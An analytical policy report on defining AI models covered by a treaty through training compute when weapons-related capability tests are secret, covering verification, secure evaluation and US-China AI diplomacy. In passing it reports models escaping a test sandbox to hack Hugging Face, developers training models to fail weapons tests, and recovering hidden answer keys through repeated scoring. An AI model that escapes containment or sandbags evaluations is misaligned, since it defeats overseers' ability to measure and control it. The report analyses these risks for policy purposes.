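# Defining AI models in a treaty by training compute when weapons-related capability tests cannot be shared

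## What a treaty must define, and the argument for using training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an AI model. Governments have begun to use it in law to decide which models a rule covers, and some proposals for international agreements on advanced AI do the same. States negotiating a treaty would like to know whether a model can help someone build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack, but the tests that show this most directly are often classified or dangerous to share. A count of operations contains no weapons knowledge, so two rival states could in principle both inspect it. The proposal is therefore to apply the treaty to any model whose training took more than an agreed amount of compute, called the compute threshold. Models above the threshold are called covered models.

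The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a basic arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled. On that comparison, a chip's performance in operations per second, written FLOP/s, is the car's speed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an illustrative international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, which prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach that threshold, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

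A capability test measures what a model can do. For example, an evaluator might ask a model why a virus culture keeps failing and score the answer against a key that virologists wrote. The key could also help someone trying to grow a virus, so its owner may refuse to share it. A test is unshareable when its questions, answers or scoring are classified or would be hazardous to release.

Training compute would stand in for such tests as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. A minimum driving age is a familiar proxy. Legislators want drivers to be mature but have no good way to measure maturity, so they use date of birth, which any police officer can check. They accept that the rule will make some careful teenagers wait and let some reckless adults drive.

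A treaty needs a test of coverage that both sides can apply with the same result. Suppose two states agree to notify each other before releasing a covered model, and one of them releases a model without notice. If both can run such a test, they can quickly establish whether the release was a breach. If coverage depends on a secret test that only the releasing state holds, the other state cannot tell whether the release was a breach or the model was honestly classified as not covered. The releasing state cannot prove that it complied, even if it did. Inside one country, a regulator or a court can settle such a dispute, but two rival powers may have nobody above them whose ruling both would accept.

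A recent understanding between the United States and China shows the difficulty. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, President Trump and President Xi agreed in November 2026 that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have not yet decided which operations count as major. Either government could therefore take an action that it considers compliant but the other considers a violation.

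### The secrecy argument

The case for a compute definition can be put in five premises.

1. Coverage should follow dangerous capability.
2. States cannot share the tests that measure this capability.
3. A definition that one party cannot check will not hold.
4. The parties can check training compute without revealing weapons knowledge.
5. Training compute tracks dangerous capability well enough.

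Therefore, a treaty should define covered models by training compute.

This report calls this the secrecy argument, and it combines ideas from several sources. The starting point, that thresholds would ideally be based on capabilities themselves, comes from MIRI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, contributes the idea that rivals need ways to check each other's claims without giving up secrets. Much of the case that compute is checkable and informative comes from Pistillo and colleagues, though they write mainly about domestic law. These sources were written for different purposes, and some support the argument more strongly than others.

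The rest of the argument is judged against the premise that a treaty should cover models with dangerous capabilities. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous no matter who trained it or how little compute they used. Drafters return to this premise when they look for dangerous models that the threshold misses, because excluding a model trained on little compute is a mistake only if the treaty is meant to cover dangerous capabilities.

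The claim that states cannot share the tests assumes that the tests are secret or hazardous, and that secrecy prevents joint use. The first assumption is true of some tests, including a classified US benchmark of 2026, but false of others, so the drafter's first job is to check each one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board offers a reason to doubt the second. Some recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which would let a developer supply a private model and an evaluator supply a private set of questions. Both could review the code that joins them, and each would learn only the final result. The Board also suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

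Either method would let a state apply a test without handing it over. The Board concedes that confidential computing is unlikely to be secure against every state-level attack. Even with better hardware, a rival could review the code and still not know whether the hidden questions measure help with weapons, or whether the test's owner chose them so that its own models would fall below the line. The safer premise is therefore the weaker one that states cannot share these tests in a way that gives both of them reason to trust the result. A drafter has to examine this claim both when sorting the tests and when designing verification.

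The claim that a definition will not hold if states cannot check it is a prediction about how states behave. The Board gives it some support by saying that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight. But states do make promises that nobody can check, and these may last for years because nobody can prove a breach. The prediction is more plausible once one side suspects the other. It is tested most when a treaty combines a compute threshold with secret national tests, because each state must then take part of the other's classification on trust.

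Compute has a good deal going for it as a thing to check. The Board lists five properties:

- Frontier models cannot do without it, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade.
- Large clusters of chips are physical and hard to hide.
- Their owners can deny access to them, as they cannot easily do with data or algorithms once these are copied.
- Inspectors can measure it.
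- Few companies control it, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

None of the five requires anyone to discuss a pathogen or a warhead. But rivals would need tamper-detecting hardware, joint audits to rule out hidden backdoors, and supply chains secure enough to prevent chips from being smuggled or altered in transit, and they do not yet have these. Developers could also rent computing capacity in another jurisdiction. The Board reports that expert estimates for building verification into the hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Given that range, the premise is only a claim about what is possible in principle. A drafter first settles a counting rule, since MIRI acknowledges that people still disagree about how to count FLOP, and then tests the premise in the work on verification.

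A state can let others inspect its compute without revealing weapons knowledge, but the inspection can still expose other sensitive information. The Board warns that basic facts such as the location or capacity of data centres could reveal other strategic information.

The main problem is the last premise, that compute tracks dangerous capability well enough. Pistillo and colleagues say that training compute corresponds to performance, with occasional surprising leaps, but that it does not capture every risk or indicate precisely how harmful a model may be. They conclude that a threshold should be used to filter models and trigger further scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations. This is sensible in domestic law, where regulators can use compute to select models and then test their capabilities.

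If states cannot share weapons-related capability tests, they lose the second stage, or at least each must carry it out alone and in private. The treaty would then have to identify the models it covers by training compute alone, whereas Pistillo and colleagues use compute and testing together. Evidence that compute is a good filter for deciding which models to test therefore does not yet show that it would work as the treaty's definition.

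MIRI supports using training compute, which it says correlates reasonably well with capability, "especially when algorithmic progress is restricted", as it would be under MIRI's own agreement. A treaty that does not restrict research cannot rely on this correlation as much, because better methods and data can produce a more capable model from less compute.

The argument also depends on which capability compute predicts. Scaling laws, which link compute to performance, predict how well a model guesses text it has not seen. MIRI notes that this measure means nothing by itself and must be tied first to benchmark scores and then to real-world abilities. Help with weapons is one of those abilities, so compute predicts it only indirectly. The premise that compute tracks capability therefore needs two checks: an estimate of how fast efficiency gains weaken the threshold, and a search for dangerous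 models that fall below it.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The last two show that compute is an acceptable proxy, but another observable quantity, such as the cost of training or the number of chips, might work better. The argument is incomplete without a comparison of these quantities, which is why a drafter has to choose a quantity before choosing a threshold.

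### Secrecy and timing

MIRI supports a compute threshold for a different reason, which this report calls the timing argument. MIRI says that people can learn a model's capabilities only after training it, "and by then it might be too late", since a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Developers can estimate compute accurately before training begins, so a rule about compute can stop a run in advance. They are also less likely to cross a compute limit by accident than a capability limit.

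It is easy to confuse the two arguments, because they share a conclusion. But imagine that every weapons-related test became public and harmless tomorrow. The secrecy argument would collapse, since states could then share the tests. The timing argument would be untouched: nobody can examine a model that does not exist yet. Now imagine instead that researchers learned to predict a model's exact abilities from small trial runs, while the weapons tests behind those predictions stayed classified. The timing argument would lose its force and the secrecy argument would keep it. (Nothing like this is available. MIRI argues that scaling laws cannot deliver such forecasts while algorithms and data are improving quickly.)

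Pistillo and colleagues list among the advantages of compute that developers can estimate it before training and that others can verify it afterwards. The timing argument depends on the estimate made before training, but for the secrecy argument a count made afterwards may be enough, provided the other side can confirm it.

Whether timing or secrecy matters more depends on what the treaty would require. If it bans certain training runs, as MIRI's draft does, timing is the main argument for compute thresholds and secrecy is an additional one. If it imposes duties before release, the model already exists and its developer can test it. Timing then matters much less, though a model can still be stolen or misused inside the company before release. The case for compute thresholds would then have to depend mainly on secrecy.

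### Where diplomacy stands

The precedents that Pistillo and colleagues cite for compute thresholds come from domestic and EU law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first, but President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act, which includes a threshold, in June 2024. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold the same year, but the governor vetoed it. In China, scholars proposed a draft law in March 2024 that would single out foundation models by compute, parameters or scale of use. None of these is a treaty, and MIRI presents its own agreement as an illustration. Treaty drafters can borrow wording from the domestic texts, but those texts assume a regulator with authority over the developer.

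The United States and China are not close to discussing which AI models a treaty would cover. In Beijing in May 2026, their leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced that the dialogue was established and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the first session as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

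Both governments confirmed the dialogue and an incident channel a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements. The Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue", while the American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general. MIRI uses nearly the same word for what it wants to prevent anyone from building. A treaty that covered "superintelligence" without defining it might apply to every chatbot on the market or to nothing.

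The incident channel can start without an agreed class of models, but it needs an agreed class of incidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that classification protocols and designated contacts would help. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

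Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Evaluators can compare methods without revealing any test questions, so the tests can stay completely secret. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should take up next, that the governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. To set binding requirements, the governments will have to decide which developers and systems the requirements cover.

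Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. American intentions are unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders want regulations, while VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

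The dialogue's next session was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as forthcoming. By then, the process had produced a first exchange of views, an agreement to set up an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

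The US and Chinese governments are also fighting over compute. AsiaOne reported that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that compute is attractive for verification because access to it can be controlled, and that it is contested for the same reason. Under a treaty based on training compute, Beijing would be asked to tell the US government how much compute Chinese developers use while that government is trying to limit their supply.

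## Checking which capability tests cannot be shared

The secrecy argument depends on the claim that states cannot share weapons-related capability tests, but a government may be able to share some parts of a test and not others. A test has at least five parts: the questions or tasks, the reference answers, the scoring rules, the score at which some duty begins, and the result for a particular model.

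In a virology test, for example, the reference answers are usually more hazardous than the questions, many of which describe failures that any graduate student has met. A scoring rule that gives one mark per correct step is harmless unless it lists the steps. Neither a pass mark of 60% nor a model's score of 71% reveals any biology.

Whether a test can eventually be shared also depends on why it is secret. Some tests contain instructions that remain hazardous and cannot be recalled once released. Others contain classified information, which only people with a clearance may see, even if someone could piece it together from published sources. Other tests contain little dangerous material, but their owners keep them secret because a developer who had the questions could train a model to answer them or, as it might prefer under a treaty, to fail them. The owner can publish these questions the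 day after the test and write new ones for the next. Sometimes a government just prefers not to disclose anything, and negotiators can try to change that.

DualChem, a recent chemistry test, mixes these reasons. Scale AI built it with the US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale withholds the data, and its policy head said this is because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The results are public, but a foreign government cannot check them without the data. About 30 leading models were right roughly half the time, and the best reached about 67%.

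Biology has both public and restricted tests. In 2024, Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that anyone can run. They removed the most sensitive material before publishing it. In 2025, Götting and colleagues reported scores on their Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, but did not make the questions generally available.

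When a capability test concerns nuclear weapons, even the result may be secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, began testing models from the developer Anthropic in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the work took place in a top secret environment and that Anthropic did not disclose the findings. Such caution is reasonable because anyone can ask a public model about weapon design, and an official who confirmed that its reply was correct would reveal the secret.

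### Executive Order 14409

The United States already uses a secret test to decide which models a policy covers. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the NSA must also determine, after consulting other officials, the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

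The steps that follow from the label are voluntary. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered. It may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and it may help choose those partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But the label itself is compulsory. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes a post in which Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He added that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind it.

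The order applies the word "classified" to the process that produces the threshold, but leaves open whether the threshold itself stays classified once officials have set it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the threshold is classified and that the government will share it only "as appropriate", though the order applies that phrase to assessments. If Axios is right, a treaty partner of the United States would know neither the test questions nor the threshold score.

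The order also called for a framework to govern the voluntary reviews, but did not classify it. The White House finished the framework on time but declined to publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that at a meeting in early August, officials let companies see the document but not scan or photograph it. People briefed on the contents told Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", and in September one source summarised the government's definition as "you know what I mean".

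This is hard to reconcile with a classified threshold. The NSA may have a precise threshold that most companies have not seen, or officials may not yet be using the benchmark as the order intended and may be deciding case by case. It is unclear from public reporting which explanation is right. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had pointed out in July that the order does not define "covered frontier model", and that narrow criteria or uncooperative developers could leave gaps.

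The reported definition excludes open models, which anyone may download. This gap is especially awkward for a treaty because many leading Chinese models are open, so a treaty that used the definition would cover closed American models but not the open Chinese models that compete with them. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said that the framework was never the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering including open models.

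Americans also have reason to want an outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, assess the standards. This would help in the United States, but China would be unlikely to trust the findings of a laboratory under contract to the Pentagon.

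A shared test is useless without access to the model. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An American official explained that the companies are American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Bloomberg also reported that the US government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

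This was a request to let the United States go first, and access has not ended altogether. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, still considered it an open question whether the unpublished framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. But Britain has to wait even though it is a close ally with its own tests, so a rival should expect worse access. The secrecy argument focuses on secret test questions, but a government with excellent questions and no access to the model is equally unable to apply a capability definition.

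The order is weaker evidence about other weapons because its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. It does not show that biological or chemical tests cannot be shared.

### What partial sharing achieves

States sometimes share the useful part of a secret. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and engineers could explain the early devices without revealing how the weapons worked.

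Anthropic and the NNSA tried something similar with AI. After a year of testing Claude, Anthropic's model, the NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. To test it, the company expanded example prompts from the NNSA into hundreds of synthetic ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the labels were right. They did all this without Anthropic seeing the classified material or the NNSA seeing users' conversations.

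In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300 prompts, about 80 would then be benign, and flagging none of 80 is consistent with a false alarm rate of 3% or 4%. Real users rarely ask about nuclear weapons with bad intent, so even a low false alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct flags. Anthropic did find false alarms after deploying the classifier. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were discussing the news, and a second tool that reviews flagged conversations together had to correct it.

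None of these figures measures what Claude can do. The classifier detects dangerous conversations, and a user's question may trigger it whether or not the model knows the answer. A government could learn from the exercise that a developer has a working safeguard, but not whether the treaty should cover the model. Partial sharing would therefore help with a duty to monitor misuse, but not with defining which models the treaty covers.

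Anthropic's work with the NNSA also relied on trust that rivals lack. Anthropic had to accept that the NNSA's indicators pointed to real dangers, because the evidence was classified. An American company can reasonably accept this from its own government, but a Chinese company given the same indicators might wonder what the NNSA had left out.

### Running a test without revealing it

The simplest way to run a test while keeping its questions hidden is to use a sealed facility that belongs to the test's owner, where the model goes in and only a result comes out. The NNSA's work shows that this is possible with classified material. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a civilian version, an AI Technology Evaluation that grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA,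 CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls the data "sequestered".

Sealed testing works today within one country. Between rival countries, a developer would have to give its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a foreign government, which could copy them. The developer could instead keep the weights at home and answer the questions remotely, but then it would see every question.

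The UN Scientific Advisory Board has suggested a jointly guarded data centre and confidential computing as ways to avoid this dilemma. The centre is still only a proposal. Confidential computing is already available, but both sides would have to trust the chip it runs on.

Cryptography would remove that need. In secure multi-party computation, the model's owner and the test's owner each split their secret into random-looking pieces, and their computers work on the pieces together. Neither side can read anything until they combine the last pieces, which reveal only the score. The method is sound in principle, but the extra calculation and messaging make it far slower than running the model normally. It suits small models but is far from practical for frontier models with hundreds of billions of weights.

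Zero-knowledge proofs, another cryptographic tool, are of limited help here. They let a developer show that a particular model earned a particular score while keeping the weights secret. But to produce the proof, the developer must run the model on the test questions, which exposes the weapons knowledge in those questions to the developer.

Even if engineers solve all this, a sealed test can still leak its answers through its scores. A state that submits a model, changes one answer and submits it again will learn from the new score whether the change was right. If the test had 600 yes-or-no questions, the state could recover the whole answer key in about 600 runs. The parties would have to limit the number of runs and report only a pass or a fail.

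Cyber tests carry a particular danger because they require the model to take actions, not just answer questions. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to The Daily Signal. A state that hosted a rival's model for a cyber test would need to contain the model as carefully as it guarded against the rival's spies.

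The hidden questions might still measure the wrong thing or favour their owner's models. Both sides could run the hidden test on open models they already have and check that the scores look sensible. This would expose a crude fraud, such as a test that every model passes, but would miss a subtle one in which the owner has dropped the questions that its own unreleased model answers best.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperating on evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities could leak sensitive security information to the other side. They find research on verification mechanisms more suitable for cooperation. Rivals could build a verification mechanism together long before they agreed on which tests to run with it.

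### How good the tests are

The more accurate the secret tests are, the more a treaty loses by doing without them. For biology, the best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology workflow, either with language models or with the internet alone. Of those with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core of the workflow, against 6.6% (about five) of those without, and the difference was not significant.

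The trial was too small to show whether the models helped or hindered participants. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

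Written tests from the same period looked more alarming. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. Yet novices with models of that generation rarely finished the work. To benefit from a model's knowledge, a beginner has to recognise the problem, ask about it and have the manual skill to carry out the advice. A treaty that relied on the written scores might have covered models that gave beginners little practical help.

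Other errors make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators may fail to find the prompts and tools that bring out its best performance, and a user may find them later. A model may also refuse to answer, and the evaluator must then judge whether it could have answered, because further training can remove a refusal. A developer who wants to stay outside the treaty can also train a model to do badly on anything that resembles a weapons test.

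Test scores also contain statistical noise. A model that gets 67% on a test of 600 questions could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 63% to 71%, even if every question is sound. With a pass mark of 65%, two honest laboratories could test the same model on different samples of questions and disagree about whether the treaty covers it.

Trials with people avoid some of these problems, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. No government could wait that long to decide whether each new model is covered.

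A training compute threshold would inherit the errors of the capability tests. Compute does not measure danger by itself, so someone must use these same imperfect tests on models trained with different amounts of compute to learn how much makes a model dangerous. The tests' flaws are therefore not a reason to prefer compute. The secrecy of the tests is a reason to prefer it only because states would at least agree about which side of a compute threshold a model falls on.

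### Sorting the tests

The position differs by weapon, and sometimes between parts of the same test.

| Field | Questions and reference answers | Scoring rules and pass mark | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Classified where they concern weapon design | Secret where they would reveal a correct answer | Not disclosed in the NNSA's tests of Claude |
| Biological | Some public; practical ones hazardous and restricted | Shareable unless they list hazardous steps | Often public |
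| Chemical | Some public; DualChem's withheld | Shareable unless they list hazardous steps | DualChem's public in aggregate |
| Cyber | Public exercises exist; the US benchmark is classified | US threshold reportedly classified | US assessments shared "as appropriate" |

The argument that capability tests cannot be shared is strongest for tests related to nuclear weapons. Their questions and answers are classified, and even a result can reveal sensitive information, so a treaty drafter should assume that no part of these tests can be shared.

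The American cyber benchmark also cannot yet be shared in full, but this is largely the government's choice. Many cyber exercises use software flaws that vendors have already repaired, so sharing their solutions does little harm. Two states could build a joint test from these exercises. It would reveal less about a model's abilities than a test built on unrepaired flaws, but an intelligence agency will not show those flaws to a rival.

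States can share only parts of their biological and chemical tests. They can exchange methods, results, and scoring rules that omit hazardous steps, but they have to restrict the most practical questions and answers. Governments may still withhold results, even though these are easy to share in principle. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, although the hazards of chemistry and biology did not require it to.

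Public benchmarks such as Li and colleagues' can be shared in full, and so can the design and findings of a trial like Hong's. Some proposals would use a public test to screen models before a secret one. But any developer can train a model on a public test, or train it to fail the test, and a treaty would give some developers a reason to do so. States could reduce this problem by writing new questions together for each round of testing. They could not do this for nuclear weapons, because the people who know which questions to ask are forbidden to discuss them with the other side.

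## Choosing the quantity to measure

States that cannot share a capability test need another quantity to decide which models a treaty covers. Training compute is the usual candidate, but drafters could instead use the number of a model's parameters (or weights), the amount and type of its training data, or the cost of training it. They could also use the capacity of a computing cluster, the developer's total research spending or the number of users.

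A good quantity meets six conditions. It tracks dangerous capability. The developer knows it before training ends, so that duties can begin in time. Another state can check it, and the check does not reveal secrets. Developers cannot easily manipulate it to escape the treaty. Finally, it leaves out small actors, because universities and start-ups can least afford to comply and inspectors cannot visit everybody.

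In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) rated eleven possible measures against a similar list and called the result a first-pass ranking. The table below adapts their ratings for training compute, parameters, data and users. They did not rate cluster capacity, training cost or research spending, and they were writing about domestic regulators, who can demand documents that a rival state cannot. The other entries are therefore judgements.

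| Quantity | Tracks dangerous capability | Known before training ends | Another state can check it | Checking exposes secrets | Hard to game | Spares small actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Yes | In principle, from records of chip use | Some, such as data centre capacity | Fairly | Yes |
| Cluster capacity | Low to medium | Yes | Yes, by visiting and counting | Some, such as data centre locations | Fairly | Yes, if the limit is high |
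| Parameters | Low to medium | Yes | Only with access to the model | Yes, the model's design | Partly | Mostly |
| Training data | Medium | Yes | Amount perhaps, quality hardly | Yes, the data | Fairly | Mostly |
| Training cost | Medium | Yes, roughly | Poorly | Yes, accounts | No | Yes |
| Developer's research spending | Low for any one model | Yes | Poorly | Yes, accounts | Partly | Yes |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | No | Partly | Some commercial data | Yes | Not always |

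Training compute's advantage is that outsiders can check it while learning relatively little else. Heim and Koessler rate its correlation with risk (the first column) as only medium, no better than that of training data and worse than that of capability tests.

Parameters are easy to count, but the count can be a misleading measure of capability. Developers can prune a model, removing weights that contribute little, without making it much less capable. Models with a "mixture of experts" design, which use only part of the model on each input, have far more parameters than their abilities would suggest. Heim and Koessler rate parameters as easy for outsiders to verify. That may be right for a regulator who can demand a model's specifications, but a rival state would have to inspect the model or take the developer's word. Training compute captures much of the same information, since training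 takes more operations when the model or the dataset is larger.

The type of training data may be the best indicator of a particular danger. President Biden's revoked executive order set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But another state would have to inspect the data to confirm what a model was trained on, and the data may be a trade secret or, for some pathogens, a hazard. The same problem led drafters away from capability tests.

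Training cost rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million in rented chips and a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million. But the compute that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, so after four years developers could train models with about four times as much compute and still stay outside a treaty with a fixed cost threshold. Governments can also lower the recorded cost without changing the model by giving a laboratory free chips or cheap electricity. California's vetoed bill included a $100 million cost condition alongside its compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that legislators added it so that the bill would not cover more and more models as compute became cheaper. That makes sense for a state protecting its start-ups, but a model's low training cost does not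 reduce the danger of a pathogen it helps design.

The number of users is unknown until a model is released, and it is a poor indicator of weapons-related capability. A model that a government keeps for its own weapons laboratory might have only a dozen users.

Effective compute adjusts training compute for algorithmic efficiency. Heim and Koessler think it could track risk better than training compute does, but they advise regulators against using it for now. Calculating it requires measuring the model's performance on an agreed test. The parties may learn little about weapons-related capabilities from a general test, and they cannot share a weapons test.

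### A filter or a definition

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny. They give six reasons:

- It correlates with capability, and so with risk.
- It is simple and cheap to calculate.
- Developers cannot reduce it without weakening the model, as long as their methods stay the same.
- They can estimate it before training, and have to do so anyway to budget for an expensive run.
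- Outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without seeing the model's design or data.
- It rises with cost, so a high threshold spares those who cannot afford large runs.

The correlation with risk is the most important of these and, as they acknowledge, the most disputed. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because it predicts dangerous abilities only indirectly. Danger also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

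The claim that compute is hard to game has weakened since Heim and Koessler made it in mid-2024. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it computes for longer before answering. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below California's proposed threshold. Developers can now get some of the benefit of a larger training run by using more compute when the model runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly that regulators could predict what a new model would do only while scale was the main source of progress.

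Heim and Koessler also say that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the safeguards should depend on the results. A developer might have to protect a model's weights against theft as soon as the model crosses the threshold, but it should be able to relax that precaution if the model turns out to be harmless. Their general rule is that cruder measures should trigger lighter and less final duties.

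The EU's AI Act sets a training-compute threshold but lets officials correct for errors in either direction. It presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can present evidence that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

If the parties to a treaty cannot share tests, they have no second stage in which to correct the compute threshold's mistakes, so they rely on compute more heavily than Heim and Koessler are willing to. For example, the United States might be unable to show that a small Chinese model is dangerous without revealing the test it used.

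The missing second stage also makes it harder to choose the threshold. Regulators can set a low threshold when later tests will release the harmless models it catches. Without those tests, every harmless model above the threshold remains subject to the full obligations. Drafters will then want to raise the threshold, but each increase exempts more of the dangerous models.

How much this matters depends on what the treaty requires. If a state only has to tell the other side that a covered model exists, mistakes do little harm and Heim and Koessler's argument applies almost unchanged. Their argument gives much less support to a ban on release or to permanent safeguards. They make an exception for thresholds high enough to affect only a few rich companies. For instance, they would accept a rule that the largest cloud providers must check who their customers are. The United States and China could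 use this exception to justify a strict treaty that covers only their biggest models, but not to claim that the treaty covers most models that could help with weapons.

### Regulating the developer

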